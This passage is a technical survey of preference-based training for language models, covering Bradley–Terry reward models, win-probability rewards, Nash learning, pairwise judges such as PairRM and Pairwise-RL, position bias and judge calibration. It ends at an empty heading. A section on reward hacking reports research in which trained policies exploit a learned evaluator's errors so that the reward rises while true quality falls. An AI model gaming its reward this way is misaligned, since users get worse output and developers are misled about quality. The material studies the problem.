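# Win probabilities as rewards: pairwise reward models, Nash learning and self-play from human preferences

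## Comparison data, scalar rewards and win probabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers first fit a second model to predict these judgments. In the standard version, this model gives each response a score on an unbounded scale, and the language model is trained to produce responses with high scores. Some newer methods, including Nash learning from human feedback and self-play preference optimization, instead reward each response with the estimated probability that it beats another response to the same prompt. This reward always lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the other response.

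### Collecting comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward by hand. This works for a game with a points counter but works badly for a household robot. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses the robot example to explain why researchers turned to human judgments. It traces the idea to two groups that independently proposed in 2011 to infer the goal from qualitative feedback, such as comparisons between behaviours. The same problem arises with language models, because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that it is far easier, for people and models alike, to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

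A well-documented early case is InstructGPT, a series of OpenAI models from 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, so the 33,000 training prompts gave many more comparisons than prompts. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. The team switched to processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

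In other projects, annotators see two responses at a time and rate how strongly they prefer one, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers often discard the strength of the preference and keep only a winner and a loser. Lambert notes that both responses may be wrong, in which case the winner is only the less bad one.

These labels are noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for random labels. Carelessness presumably explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, cultural context, time pressure and ambiguity among the influences on a label, and warns that a labeler may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. A probability is a natural summary of data like this. If seven raters in ten prefer the first response, 0.7 preserves the split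 that the verdict "the first is better" would discard.

Language models now supply a good deal of the feedback too. In the basic procedure, a developer gives a model the prompt and two answers and asks it to choose between them. According to Lambert, it is not public how much of the preference data behind today's leading models comes from people and how much from other models.

### From comparisons to one score per response

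Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

P(y beats y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

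Here x is the prompt, y and y' are two responses, and σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Elo ratings in chess also apply a sigmoid to the difference between two ratings. The table lists a few values of σ, and its last column gives −log σ(gap), the training loss when the judge preferred the higher-scoring response.

| Score gap | Odds of winning | Win probability | Training loss |
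|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 10 | about 22,000 to 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

Increasing the score gap from 0 to 2 raises the win probability by 0.38. Increasing it from 2 to 10 adds only another 0.12, because the probability cannot exceed 1.

To fit the scores, developers replace a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number, and run the model on both responses of each labeled pair. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. The result is a scalar reward model, which takes one response on its own and returns an unbounded score.

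The labels in this procedure don't give the absolute quality of a response. Scores of 3 and 1 imply the same probability as scores of 103 and 101, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues fixed it by shifting all scores so that the answers their labelers wrote had an average score of zero. The formula also sets no upper limit on the gap between two scores. If the data always favour one response over another, widening the gap always lowers the loss a little further.

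Bradley–Terry is an assumption about the judges that can be false. It excludes cyclic preferences (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) cites this restriction as a reason to treat preference learning as a game.

### Maximizing the score, at a price

The language model in training goes by the name of policy, written π: for each prompt it defines a probability for every possible response. The model from which training starts is the reference policy, μ. In the InstructGPT recipe μ was a GPT-3 model that the team had first fine-tuned on demonstrations, for about 13,000 prompts. The last stage needed no human labels at all. The team ran the policy on 31,000 further prompts, scored its responses with the reward model, and updated the policy to raise the quantity

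average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, μ).

The second term, weighted by β, is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the reference policy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log μ(y | x) over responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows large when the new policy often produces text that the reference policy would almost never produce. In practice, a program samples a response from π, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens (word fragments) under each model, and subtracts μ's sum from π's. The usual update algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Both make a sampled response more likely if it scored higher than expected and less likely if it scored lower. Lambert, in the September 2026 version of his book, still describes the KL penalty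 as part of most RLHF implementations.

The policy that maximizes this objective gives each response a probability proportional to μ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β), so training multiplies the old odds between two responses by the exponential of their score gap divided by β. When β is small, the penalty is weak and small errors in the score change these odds a great deal. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their scores differ by 2, the optimal policy with β = 1 produces the higher-scoring one 7.4 times as often as the other, which matches the Bradley–Terry odds exactly. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 485 million to 1.

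### Win probabilities

A preference model takes the prompt and both responses and returns P(y beats y' | x) directly. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret the number as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y'. They require it to be antisymmetric, meaning that the two orders sum to 1:

P(y beats y' | x) + P(y' beats y | x) = 1.

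It follows that any response has a win probability of 1/2 against itself. The definition requires nothing else, so the probabilities need not come from underlying scores. Every scalar reward model implies a preference model, since the sigmoid of the score difference gives a win probability, but not every preference model can be derived from a scalar reward model. A developer can therefore train on win probabilities without a pairwise model by computing them from scores, but those probabilities inherit every restriction of the scores.

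The same notation extends from single responses to policies. P(y beats π' | x) is the average probability that response y to prompt x beats a response from the opponent policy π'. P(π beats π') is the average of this probability over prompts and the responses of π. A language model has too many possible responses to enumerate, so training and evaluation rely on samples. A policy's win rate is the share of sampled comparisons it wins, which is an estimate of its win probability.

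A response's average win probability can differ from the sigmoid of its average score gap. Suppose a response scores 10 and the opponent produces, equally often, responses that score 10, 8 and 0. The sigmoid turns the gaps of 0, 2 and 10 into win probabilities of 0.5, 0.88 and 1.0, which average 0.79. The average gap is 4, and its sigmoid is 0.98.

Average score and average win probability can disagree about which of two policies is better. Suppose one policy always produces responses that score 2, while another produces a response that scores 10 in three cases out of ten and a response that scores 0 in the other seven. The erratic policy has the higher average score, 3 against 2. Yet under the Bradley–Terry formula the steady one wins about 62% of comparisons, because a response that scores 10 wins its comparison only once, however large the margin. Neither criterion is wrong, but only the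 average score gives extra credit for winning by more. Munos and colleagues also stress that the policy with the highest score may not have the highest chance of winning, even when the Bradley–Terry formula describes the judges perfectly.

Methods that reward win probabilities usually keep the KL penalty, with a weight conventionally written τ. In the simplest case, the policy maximizes P(π beats π') − τ · KL(π, μ). The opponent π' may change during training. Some methods aim for a Nash equilibrium of the preference model, which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Values of β and τ are not comparable across papers, because β weighs the penalty against a score of arbitrary scale, while τ weighs it against a probability, which cannot exceed 1.

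### Bounded and relative

A win-probability reward has two distinct properties. It is bounded between 0 and 1, so swapping one response for another changes the reward by at most 1. It is also relative, meaning that the same response earns a higher reward against a weak opponent than against a strong one.

A reward can be bounded or relative without being both. Applying the sigmoid to a single response's score bounds the reward but doesn't make it relative. If a developer instead subtracts a baseline response's score from each new score, the reward is relative but has no bound. Subtraction alone changes little, because it lowers the reward of every response to a given prompt by the same amount and so doesn't change the best policy.

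The choice of baseline matters once a sigmoid is applied to the difference in scores. For example, two responses with scores of 2 and 10 have win probabilities of 0.88 and nearly 1 against a baseline response that scores 0, a difference of only 0.12. Against a baseline that scores 8, their win probabilities are 0.002 and 0.88, a difference of 0.88. Under the scalar reward, the difference is 8 points in both cases. A win-probability reward therefore gives the strongest incentive to improve when the policy and its opponent are closely matched, and very little when one is much stronger.

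A win probability depends on the opponent. In self-play, the opponent is the current policy itself, so antisymmetry fixes the average win probability at exactly 1/2, whether the model is improving or getting worse. Progress therefore has to be measured some other way.

### Reward hacking

A learned evaluator makes mistakes whatever form the reward takes, and training reinforces the responses it rates highly, even when the rating is a mistake. Reward hacking, or overoptimization, happens when training raises the reward by exploiting these mistakes while true quality stalls or falls. The KL penalty is largely meant to limit this.

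Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. In their setup, the KL penalty acted much like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model.

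Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in methods that train no separate reward model, so removing that component does not remove the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with current open models. They concluded that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the KL distance the policy is allowed to move. If this relation holds, and ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data-limited ceiling by about 40%. Their evidence comes from selecting and reweighting responses from a fixed model, with a second model as the judge, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future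 work.

Munos and colleagues suggest that optimizing preferences directly, without a scalar reward, could avoid reward hacking, but they do not show that it does. A preference model is also a learned proxy. Bounding the reward limits how much a policy can gain from a single error, but does not make errors less common.

### What distinguishes the methods

Methods that train on win probabilities differ mainly in their judge, their opponent and their policy update. The judge may be a scalar reward model plus a sigmoid, a model trained on pairs, or a general-purpose language model given a written question. The opponent may be one fixed baseline response per prompt, further samples from the same policy, an earlier version of the policy, or a blend of several versions. The update may be a PPO-style policy-gradient algorithm or a regression that fits the policy's log-probabilities to the observed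 win rates. The main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, for instance, combines a trained pairwise judge, an opponent that blends the current policy with the reference policy in an adjustable proportion, and a policy-gradient update.

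## How a model estimates which of two responses is better

Most preference models process both responses together. The General Preference Model instead processes each response separately and then compares the results, so it needs much less compute when there are many responses to compare.

### A small encoder: PairRM

Experiments with self-play preference optimization have relied on PairRM, a small judge that began as a ranking tool. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) developed the tool in *LLM-Blender* to pick the best answer to each prompt from 11 open-source language models. They argued that competent models' answers often differ only slightly, so a judge that scores each answer alone may miss differences that a side-by-side comparison would reveal.

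Jiang and colleagues' ranker is an encoder, a language model that turns text into vectors instead of writing new text. Its input is a single sequence containing the prompt and both responses, with a marker in front of each part. The encoder processes the whole sequence at once, so the vector for each response also reflects the other response. A small network converts each response's vector, together with the prompt's vector, into a score. Jiang and colleagues subtract the second score from the first and call the result the model's "confidence" that the first response is better. A sigmoid turns this difference into the judge's output.

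The calculation resembles the Bradley–Terry formula, but each response's score also depends on the response it is compared with, so the judge can represent cyclic preferences. In the original experiments, the training labels came from automatic measures of similarity to a reference answer, not from people.

### A language model that answers a question

A developer can also give a language model a written question comparing the two responses. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes Pairwise-RL, a ByteDance training system that does this. The judge's input contains the prompt, both responses and, where needed, a special rule for judging. The input ends with a question about whether one response is better than the other and an instruction to answer yes or no.

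A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program reads the probability of "yes" without sampling an answer. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on 261,760 human-labeled comparisons, which raised the probability of the correct word for each one. Because nearly all the probability falls on "yes" and "no", the output is approximately σ(z_yes − z_no), where z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the two words.

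*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method with different wording. It labels the responses A and B in the judge's prompt and uses the probability of the token "A" to estimate P(y beats y' | x).

### A judge that reasons first

Some judges write an analysis of the two responses before naming a winner. *R-Align*, by Lai, Huang and colleagues, describes a set-up in which a program then extracts the verdict from the text. One run therefore yields only "A" or "B". To get a number between 0 and 1, developers run the judge several times with random sampling and take the share of runs that name the first response. This estimate is coarse when there are few runs. If the true share is 0.7, an estimate from eight runs has a standard error of about 0.16.

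The probability of the final word is a poor substitute because it depends on the analysis the judge has just written. It may be close to 1 for "A" in one run and close to 1 for "B" in the next.

The share of runs also doesn't measure how much people disagree. If 70% of raters prefer the first response, a judge that picks that response in every run gives a share of 1.0 instead of 0.7.

### Position bias

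When a model reads two responses in one sequence, their order affects its estimate of which is better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the architecture in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. Language models encode the position of each token, and most of them process each token using only the tokens before it. The first response can therefore influence how the model processes the second, but not the reverse.

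The simplest treatment is to shuffle the order of responses in the training data, so that neither position predicts the winner. Jiang et al. and Liu et al. both do this, but according to Zhang et al., the output is still highly asymmetric.

Pairwise-RL trains the judge on each pair in both orders within the same batch, and adds a loss term that penalizes the squared difference between its two estimates of the same response's win probability. Suppose the judge gives response y a win probability of 0.9 when y comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The squared difference is 0.25, and with the weight of 0.1 that Xu and colleagues chose, it adds 0.025 to the loss. They kept the weight small to preserve some difference between the positions.

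When the judge later supplies rewards, the system queries it in both orders and averages the answers:

P(y beats y' | x) = ½ · [p(yes | y, y') + p(no | y', y)].

Here p(yes | y, y') is the probability of "yes" when the question is whether y is better than y', and p(no | y', y) is the probability of "no" when the question is whether y' is better than y. In the example, the average is 0.65 for y and 0.35 for y', so the two win probabilities sum to 1, as antisymmetry requires.

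If the two responses are identical, both queries contain the same text, so the probabilities of "yes" and "no" come from the same distribution. They sum to 1 if the program ignores all other words, which makes their average exactly 0.5. A general tendency to answer "yes" cancels out in the same way. Averaging does not remove errors that are the same in both orders, such as a preference for long responses, and it doubles the number of queries.

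### One embedding per response

The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues has no position bias, because the two responses never appear in the same sequence. A language model reads the prompt and one response and outputs a short vector v, the response's embedding. The score for a pair is

s(y beats y' | x) = ⟨R v_y, v_y'⟩,

and the win probability is σ(s). The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. In two dimensions, R is the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which rotates a vector a quarter turn anticlockwise. For the embeddings (a, b) and (a', b'), the score works out as a·b' − b·a'.

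Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of this score, a property called skew-symmetry. The two responses' win probabilities therefore always sum to one, and the model needs no training penalty or averaging to ensure this.

For vectors of length 1, the score is the sine of the angle from the first vector anticlockwise to the second. A response therefore beats every response that lies less than half a turn ahead of it. Three responses spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle. Take A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87):

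| Comparison | a·b' − b·a' | Score | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| B against C | (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| C against A | (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the second coordinate is always 1. The embeddings are then (r, 1) and (r', 1), and the score is r − r'. These vectors all point into the upper half of the plane, so a chain of wins can never lead back to the response it started from.

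The full model sums the scores from several two-dimensional blocks, weighting each block by an amount that depends on the prompt. A weight of 3 on the block in the example would raise each win probability from 0.70 to 0.93. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough dimensions, such embeddings can reproduce any skew-symmetric table of scores for a finite set of responses.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues built four sets of cyclic comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings on several criteria. In one set, the honest response beats the truthful one, the truthful one beats the helpful one, and the helpful one beats the honest one. The General Preference Model predicted every test comparison correctly in all four sets, while a Bradley–Terry model reached between 50% and 62.9%. A single ranking can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the highest of these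 scores is close to the ceiling, and the paper is a little harsh in likening the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing. The experiment shows that the General Preference Model can learn cycles when the data contain them, but not how often human raters produce them.

### The cost of comparisons

A judge that reads two responses together needs a separate run for every pair. K responses form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes K(K − 1) runs. The General Preference Model needs only K runs, one to embed each response. It still computes a score for every pair, but each score takes only a few multiplications on vectors of two to eight numbers, which is negligible compared with running a language model.

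| Judge | Model runs to compare 10 responses with one another |
|---|---|
| Joint reader, one order | 45 |
| Joint reader, both orders | 90 |
| Reasoning judge, both orders, 8 samples each | 720 |
| General Preference Model | 10 |

A model that reads two responses together needs 4,950 runs to compare every pair among 100 responses, even if it reads each pair in only one order. *IRPM* cites this amount of computation as its motivation for training judges that score responses one at a time. A reasoning judge also needs more computation per run because it writes an analysis each time.

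Developers can avoid most comparisons if they need only the best response. Jiang and colleagues keep the best candidate so far and compare it with each remaining candidate in turn, which takes N − 1 comparisons for N candidates. If the preferences form a cycle, though, the final winner depends on the order of the candidates. Comparing every response with one fixed baseline also keeps the number of comparisons proportional to the number of responses.

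A model that reads the responses separately cannot check a claim in one against the other. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a scalar model to reproduce the verdicts of their pairwise judge. The scalar model's estimates were inaccurate, which they attribute to the fact that it was never given both responses together. Their model gave each response a single score, so the result may not fully apply to models that give each response a vector.

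### How often judges are right

Xu and colleagues compared their yes/no judge with a conventional scalar reward model on in-domain company data, prompts from outside the training distribution, and RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs with a known winner. The table gives the share of comparisons each judge got right.

| Test data | Pairwise, response in front | Pairwise, response at the back | Pairwise, both orders averaged | Scalar |
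|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 0.683 | 0.684 | 0.695 | 0.658 |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.744 | 0.705 | 0.744 | 0.709 |
| RewardBench | 0.895 | 0.902 | 0.910 | comparable |

The pairwise judge was ahead by 3.7 points on in-domain data and 3.5 points on out-of-distribution data, but had no clear advantage on RewardBench, which Xu and colleagues regard as relatively easy. Averaging the two response orders added about one point on in-domain data and RewardBench but nothing on out-of-distribution data. The gap of nearly four points between the orders on out-of-distribution data suggests that position still mattered after all the countermeasures. An accuracy of about 70% is close to the rate at which the InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other.

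These results do not isolate the benefit of reading both responses together, because the models also differed in output format. The pairwise judge answered in words, while the scalar model had a conventional numerical output.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses in two ways. It scored each response separately from 0 to 100, and it compared the two directly, with ties allowed. Separate scoring produced ties in 59.8% of pairs, because the model used only about 20 different scores, while direct comparison produced ties in 3.9%. With each unresolved tie counted as half right, accuracy was 60.5% for separate scoring and 80.6% for direct comparison. Direct comparison got 78.5% right on the pairs that had a winner in the reference labels but were tied under separate scoring.

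Most of this gain comes from breaking ties. Where both methods gave a verdict, agreement was 75.2% for separate scores and 81.1% for direct comparison, a much smaller difference. A trained scalar reward model outputs a continuous number and rarely produces an exact tie, so Landesberg's result applies more to asking a chatbot for marks out of 100 than to scalar rewards in general.

The General Preference Model also beat a Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench, by a margin that depended on the underlying language model. With Gemma-2B, the average score rose from 74.85% to 82.29%. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 90.56% to 91.90%, but the scores for safety and reasoning fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues report the best of four embedding sizes for each language model, which slightly favors the General Preference Model.

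Better training data can matter as much as the design of the judge. Liu and colleagues point out that if 80% of the winning responses in a dataset are longer than the losing ones, a judge can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. They added pairs in which one or both responses were written for unrelated prompts. They labeled the on-topic response as the winner, or the pair as a tie if both were off-topic. This raised their pairwise judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%.

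Lai and colleagues tested newer general-purpose models as judges. Each model wrote an explanation with its verdict. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro chose the labeled winner in 76–80% of cases on HelpSteer3, 90–93% on RewardBench 2 and 63–70% on PPE-Preference. Extended reasoning did not reliably help. The thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the standard version on two of the three benchmarks, but GPT-5's thinking version did worse than its chat version on all three.

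A judge can also choose the better response for a bad reason. In one example from Lai and colleagues, a user describes a presentation that went terribly, and the judge correctly chooses the more sympathetic reply but justifies the choice by citing the reply's bulleted list. On HelpSteer3, the share of correct verdicts with unsound explanations ranged from 5.6% for Gemini 3 Pro to 59% for a specialized judge with 32 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and graded the others against them, so its own figure may be too low.

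### Probability or confidence

Accuracy depends only on whether the model's output is above or below 0.5, but a training method that uses the output as a reward is also affected by its exact value. For example, tripling the log-odds of every estimate changes 0.6 to 0.77 and 0.8 to 0.985 without changing which response is rated better.

A judge is calibrated if, for example, the first response wins 80% of the comparisons to which the judge assigns 0.8. The training loss encourages calibration on data like the training set but doesn't guarantee it on other data. Until a developer has checked the judge's output against human votes, it is safer to treat that output as a confidence score than as a probability.

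Recent evidence supports that caution. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) both describe judges whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. Landesberg grouped GPT-5's pairwise verdicts by confidence and compared each group's confidence with its share of correct verdicts. The average gap was 0.27 when confidence came from token probabilities and 0.12 when the prompt asked GPT-5 to state the probability that response A was better. The larger gap is a concern for methods that use raw token probabilities as rewards, but it may not apply to Pairwise-RL's judge, which was specially trained for this task, unlike GPT-5.

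A simple correction often calibrates a judge's estimates. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) multiplies each judge's scores by a fitted factor before applying the sigmoid. Afterward, seven of eight judges had an average calibration error between 0.027 and 0.058 relative to human votes. The exception was Qwen3.5-27B, whose estimates were about 10 percentage points too high at every level of confidence. On another dataset, ComparIA, two of seven judges remained poorly calibrated, so the correction may fail on new data.

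Querying the judge with the responses in both orders also helps measure its uncertainty. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages the two answers and treats an average near 0.5 as a sign of uncertainty. This signal was better calibrated than standard confidence measures. *SCOPE* also sets a confidence threshold below which the judge abstains. With a target error rate of 10%, between 9.7% and 9.9% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. The guarantee on the error rate assumes that new comparisons resemble those used to set the threshold, which may not hold during training because the policy's responses keep changing.

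PairRM is poorly calibrated on responses that are similar in meaning. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found that it often gave win probabilities far from 0.5 even when the measured similarity between two responses exceeded 0.9. Some of these confident predictions may be correct. Jiang and colleagues designed PairRM because short responses can differ by a few words and still vary greatly in helpfulness. But one would expect win probabilities to move closer to 0.5 on average as responses become more alike, and PairRM's stayed far from it.

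## Rewarding the probability of beating a fixed baseline

The simplest way to train on win probabilities is to give every prompt a fixed opponent. This can be one stored response or a frozen policy, such as the starting model. The reward for each new response is the judge's estimate of the probability that it beats the opponent, with the usual KL penalty applied.

### The objective and its optimum

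For a prompt x with a stored baseline response y\*, let w(y) stand for P(y beats y\* | x). If the opponent is a policy π', w(y) is the average win probability P(y beats π' | x). Training maximizes

average of w(y) over responses from π − τ · KL(π, μ).

The best policy has an exact formula, which Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, derive in a few lines. Start from a candidate policy

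π\*(y | x) = μ(y | x) · exp(w(y) / τ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives w(y) = τ · log(π\*(y | x) / μ(y | x)) + τ · log Z. Substituting this expression for w(y) turns the objective into

τ · log Z − τ · KL(π, π\*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore largest when π is π\*.

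This is the score-based optimum with w/τ in place of r/β. Two win probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so training changes the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/τ), which is 2.7 for τ = 1 and about 22,000 for τ = 0.1. The judge's calibration also matters, because overstating a response's win probability by 0.1 multiplies its odds against any other response by 2.7 when τ = 0.1 and by about 22,000 when τ = 0.01.

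Zhang and Ranganath compare the two optima on three responses whose win probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry model. A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.7, and A beats C with probability 0.778. The opponent is the starting model. Their starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 0.9, so the table uses them rescaled to sum to 1.

| Response | Starting model | Average win probability | Optimum for win probability, τ = 0.1 | Optimum for score, β = 0.1 |
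|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The score-based policy is far more concentrated, mostly because scores and win probabilities are on different scales. A and B differ by 0.41 in score but by 0.095 in average win probability. Lowering τ to about 0.023 would make the win-probability policy choose A 99% of the time too.

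### Expected score and win probability

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the judges exactly and nothing restricts the policy, the best policy under either reward always gives the highest-scoring response. Zhang and Ranganath prove that this holds for every fixed opponent.

The rewards can lead to different optimal policies when the choice of policies is restricted. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, whose scores are 0, log 9 (about 2.20) and log 2 (about 0.69). By the Bradley–Terry formula, y₂ beats y₁ with probability 9/10, y₃ beats y₁ with probability 2/3, and y₃ beats y₂ with probability 2/11. Suppose that the only available policies produce y₁, the lowest-scoring response, exactly twice as often as y₂, the highest-scoring one.

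Every available policy is a blend of two extremes. One produces y₁ two-thirds of the time and y₂ one-third of the time, for an average score of 0.73. The other always produces y₃ and scores 0.69. Maximizing the score therefore selects the mixture of y₁ and y₂. Yet y₃ beats that mixture with probability

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99,

or about 50.5%, a narrow win.

With a fixed baseline, the winner in this example also depends on which response serves as the baseline:

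| Fixed baseline | Win probability of the mixture | Win probability of always producing y₃ |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| y₂ | 0.233 | 0.182 |
| y₃ | 0.495 | 0.500 |

The mixture does better against y₂, the strongest response, because a third of the time it produces y₂ itself and then has an even chance of winning. Training against y₂ would therefore produce the mixture, while training against y₁ or y₃ would produce the policy that always gives y₃.

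The two-to-one restriction looks artificial, but Munos and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty can impose a soft version of it. Suppose the policy first decides whether to produce y₃ and otherwise chooses between y₁ and y₂. A heavy penalty on the choice between y₁ and y₂ would keep the ratio of their probabilities near two to one. An ordinary KL penalty puts the same weight on both decisions, so it would not reproduce the example exactly. But a neural network also cannot adjust the probability of every response independently, and restrictions of that kind can give the two objectives different optimal policies.

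### The argument for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath go further and argue that win rate is the only evaluation that respects preference data. By an evaluation they mean a rule that takes a policy, a set of prompts and an opponent and returns a number. They require two things of it:

- With one prompt, one response and one opposing response, the number must rise with the probability that the response wins.
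- If the policy, the prompts or the opponent are a mixture of two parts, the number must be the same mixture of the results for each part.

They prove that the only evaluations that meet both conditions are averages of h(P(y beats y' | x)), where h is any increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this average is the ordinary win rate.

The theorem is less restrictive than the slogan suggests. If h converts probabilities to log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the evaluation is the average score minus a constant. Average score is therefore also a form of win rate, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the ordinary, bounded win rate. The choice of h determines which improvements count most. Raising a win probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.4 to the ordinary win rate and 2.2 to the log-odds. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.09 to the win rate but 2.4 to the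 log-odds.

The argument is stronger when the Bradley–Terry model fails, because the average score then need not match any form of win rate. I think its weak point is the mixing condition, and that this weakness is understated in the literature.

For instance, it rules out an evaluation that penalizes a policy for failing badly on a few prompts, which a developer might reasonably want. The theorem also takes the opponent as given and doesn't cover how to choose one.

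The same quantity appears in work on best-of-N systems, which sample N responses and return the one with the highest score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates the probability that the returned response beats an ordinary one from a fixed reference policy. This requires comparison data but not the Bradley–Terry assumption.

Zhang and Ranganath also tested whether the choice of h matters in practice. They used PPO to train Pythia-2.8b, a small model from 2023, to beat responses from its own starting version. They tried three reward functions (the win probability, its logarithm and its log-odds), four penalty weights and three kinds of judge on two datasets. They used a separate model as the true judge, both to label the data and to measure the final win rates.

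No reward function consistently performed best. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, leaving out the heaviest penalty, win probability produced win rates between 64.6% and 69.9% over the starting model, while log-odds ranged from 42.0% to 70.5%. Win probability's apparent advantage in stability mostly disappeared on the OpenAssistant data, where the ranges were 52.0–66.7% and 44.3–66.7%. Even access to the true judge did not reliably improve results. The final training loss predicted the win rate better than any of these choices, and Zhang and Ranganath conclude that successful optimization matters more than which optimum the objective has in theory.

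### How Pairwise-RL trains a policy

Pairwise-RL, the ByteDance system with the yes/no judge, applies this objective with one stored response per prompt. Training runs as follows:

1. Before training, the team samples n responses to each prompt from the starting model, scores them with a scalar reward model and stores the best one as y\*.
2. During training, the policy writes a response y to the prompt.
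3. The judge compares y with y\* in both orders, and the average of its two estimates becomes the reward.
4. A second network, the value model, reads the text token by token and predicts the final reward. Comparing these predictions with the actual reward gives each token an advantage, which is positive if things went better than expected.
5. PPO updates the policy with these advantages and limits how far a single update can go.

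Xu and colleagues call y\* the "ground truth", although no person has checked it. They would prefer human-written responses but consider them too costly for a large set of prompts. They also expect the judge to be more reliable when both responses come from similar models.

The fourth step has a problem that ordinary PPO does not. The reward depends on y\*, but the policy is not given y\* when it generates a response. If the value model isn't given y\* either, it has to estimate the baseline's strength from the prompt. A good response might earn 0.9 against a weak baseline and 0.3 against a strong one, and the value model could not distinguish the two cases.

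Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds y\* to the value model's input. This makes the reward easier to predict, but the policy doesn't receive y\*, and they worry that this mismatch could push its updates in the wrong direction. That worry may be overstated, because the value estimate in the basic policy-gradient formula is only a point of comparison and doesn't change the average update as long as it doesn't depend on the token the policy is about to choose.

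The alternative keeps y\* out of the value model's input and trains a scalar reward model to imitate the judge. The policy still learns from the judge's win probabilities, while the value model learns from the scalar scores. The imitation was inaccurate, and the loss function may have contributed. It trains the difference between two scores to match the judge's win probability, but identical responses have a score difference of 0 and a win probability of 0.5, so the match cannot be exact.

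On a smaller in-house model, showing y\* to the value model worked better in five of six categories. Reasoning rose from 36.8 to 39.5 and coding from 15.8 to 18.9, while instruction following fell from 38.4 to 38.0. The team used this version for its main experiment.

### The comparison with ordinary PPO

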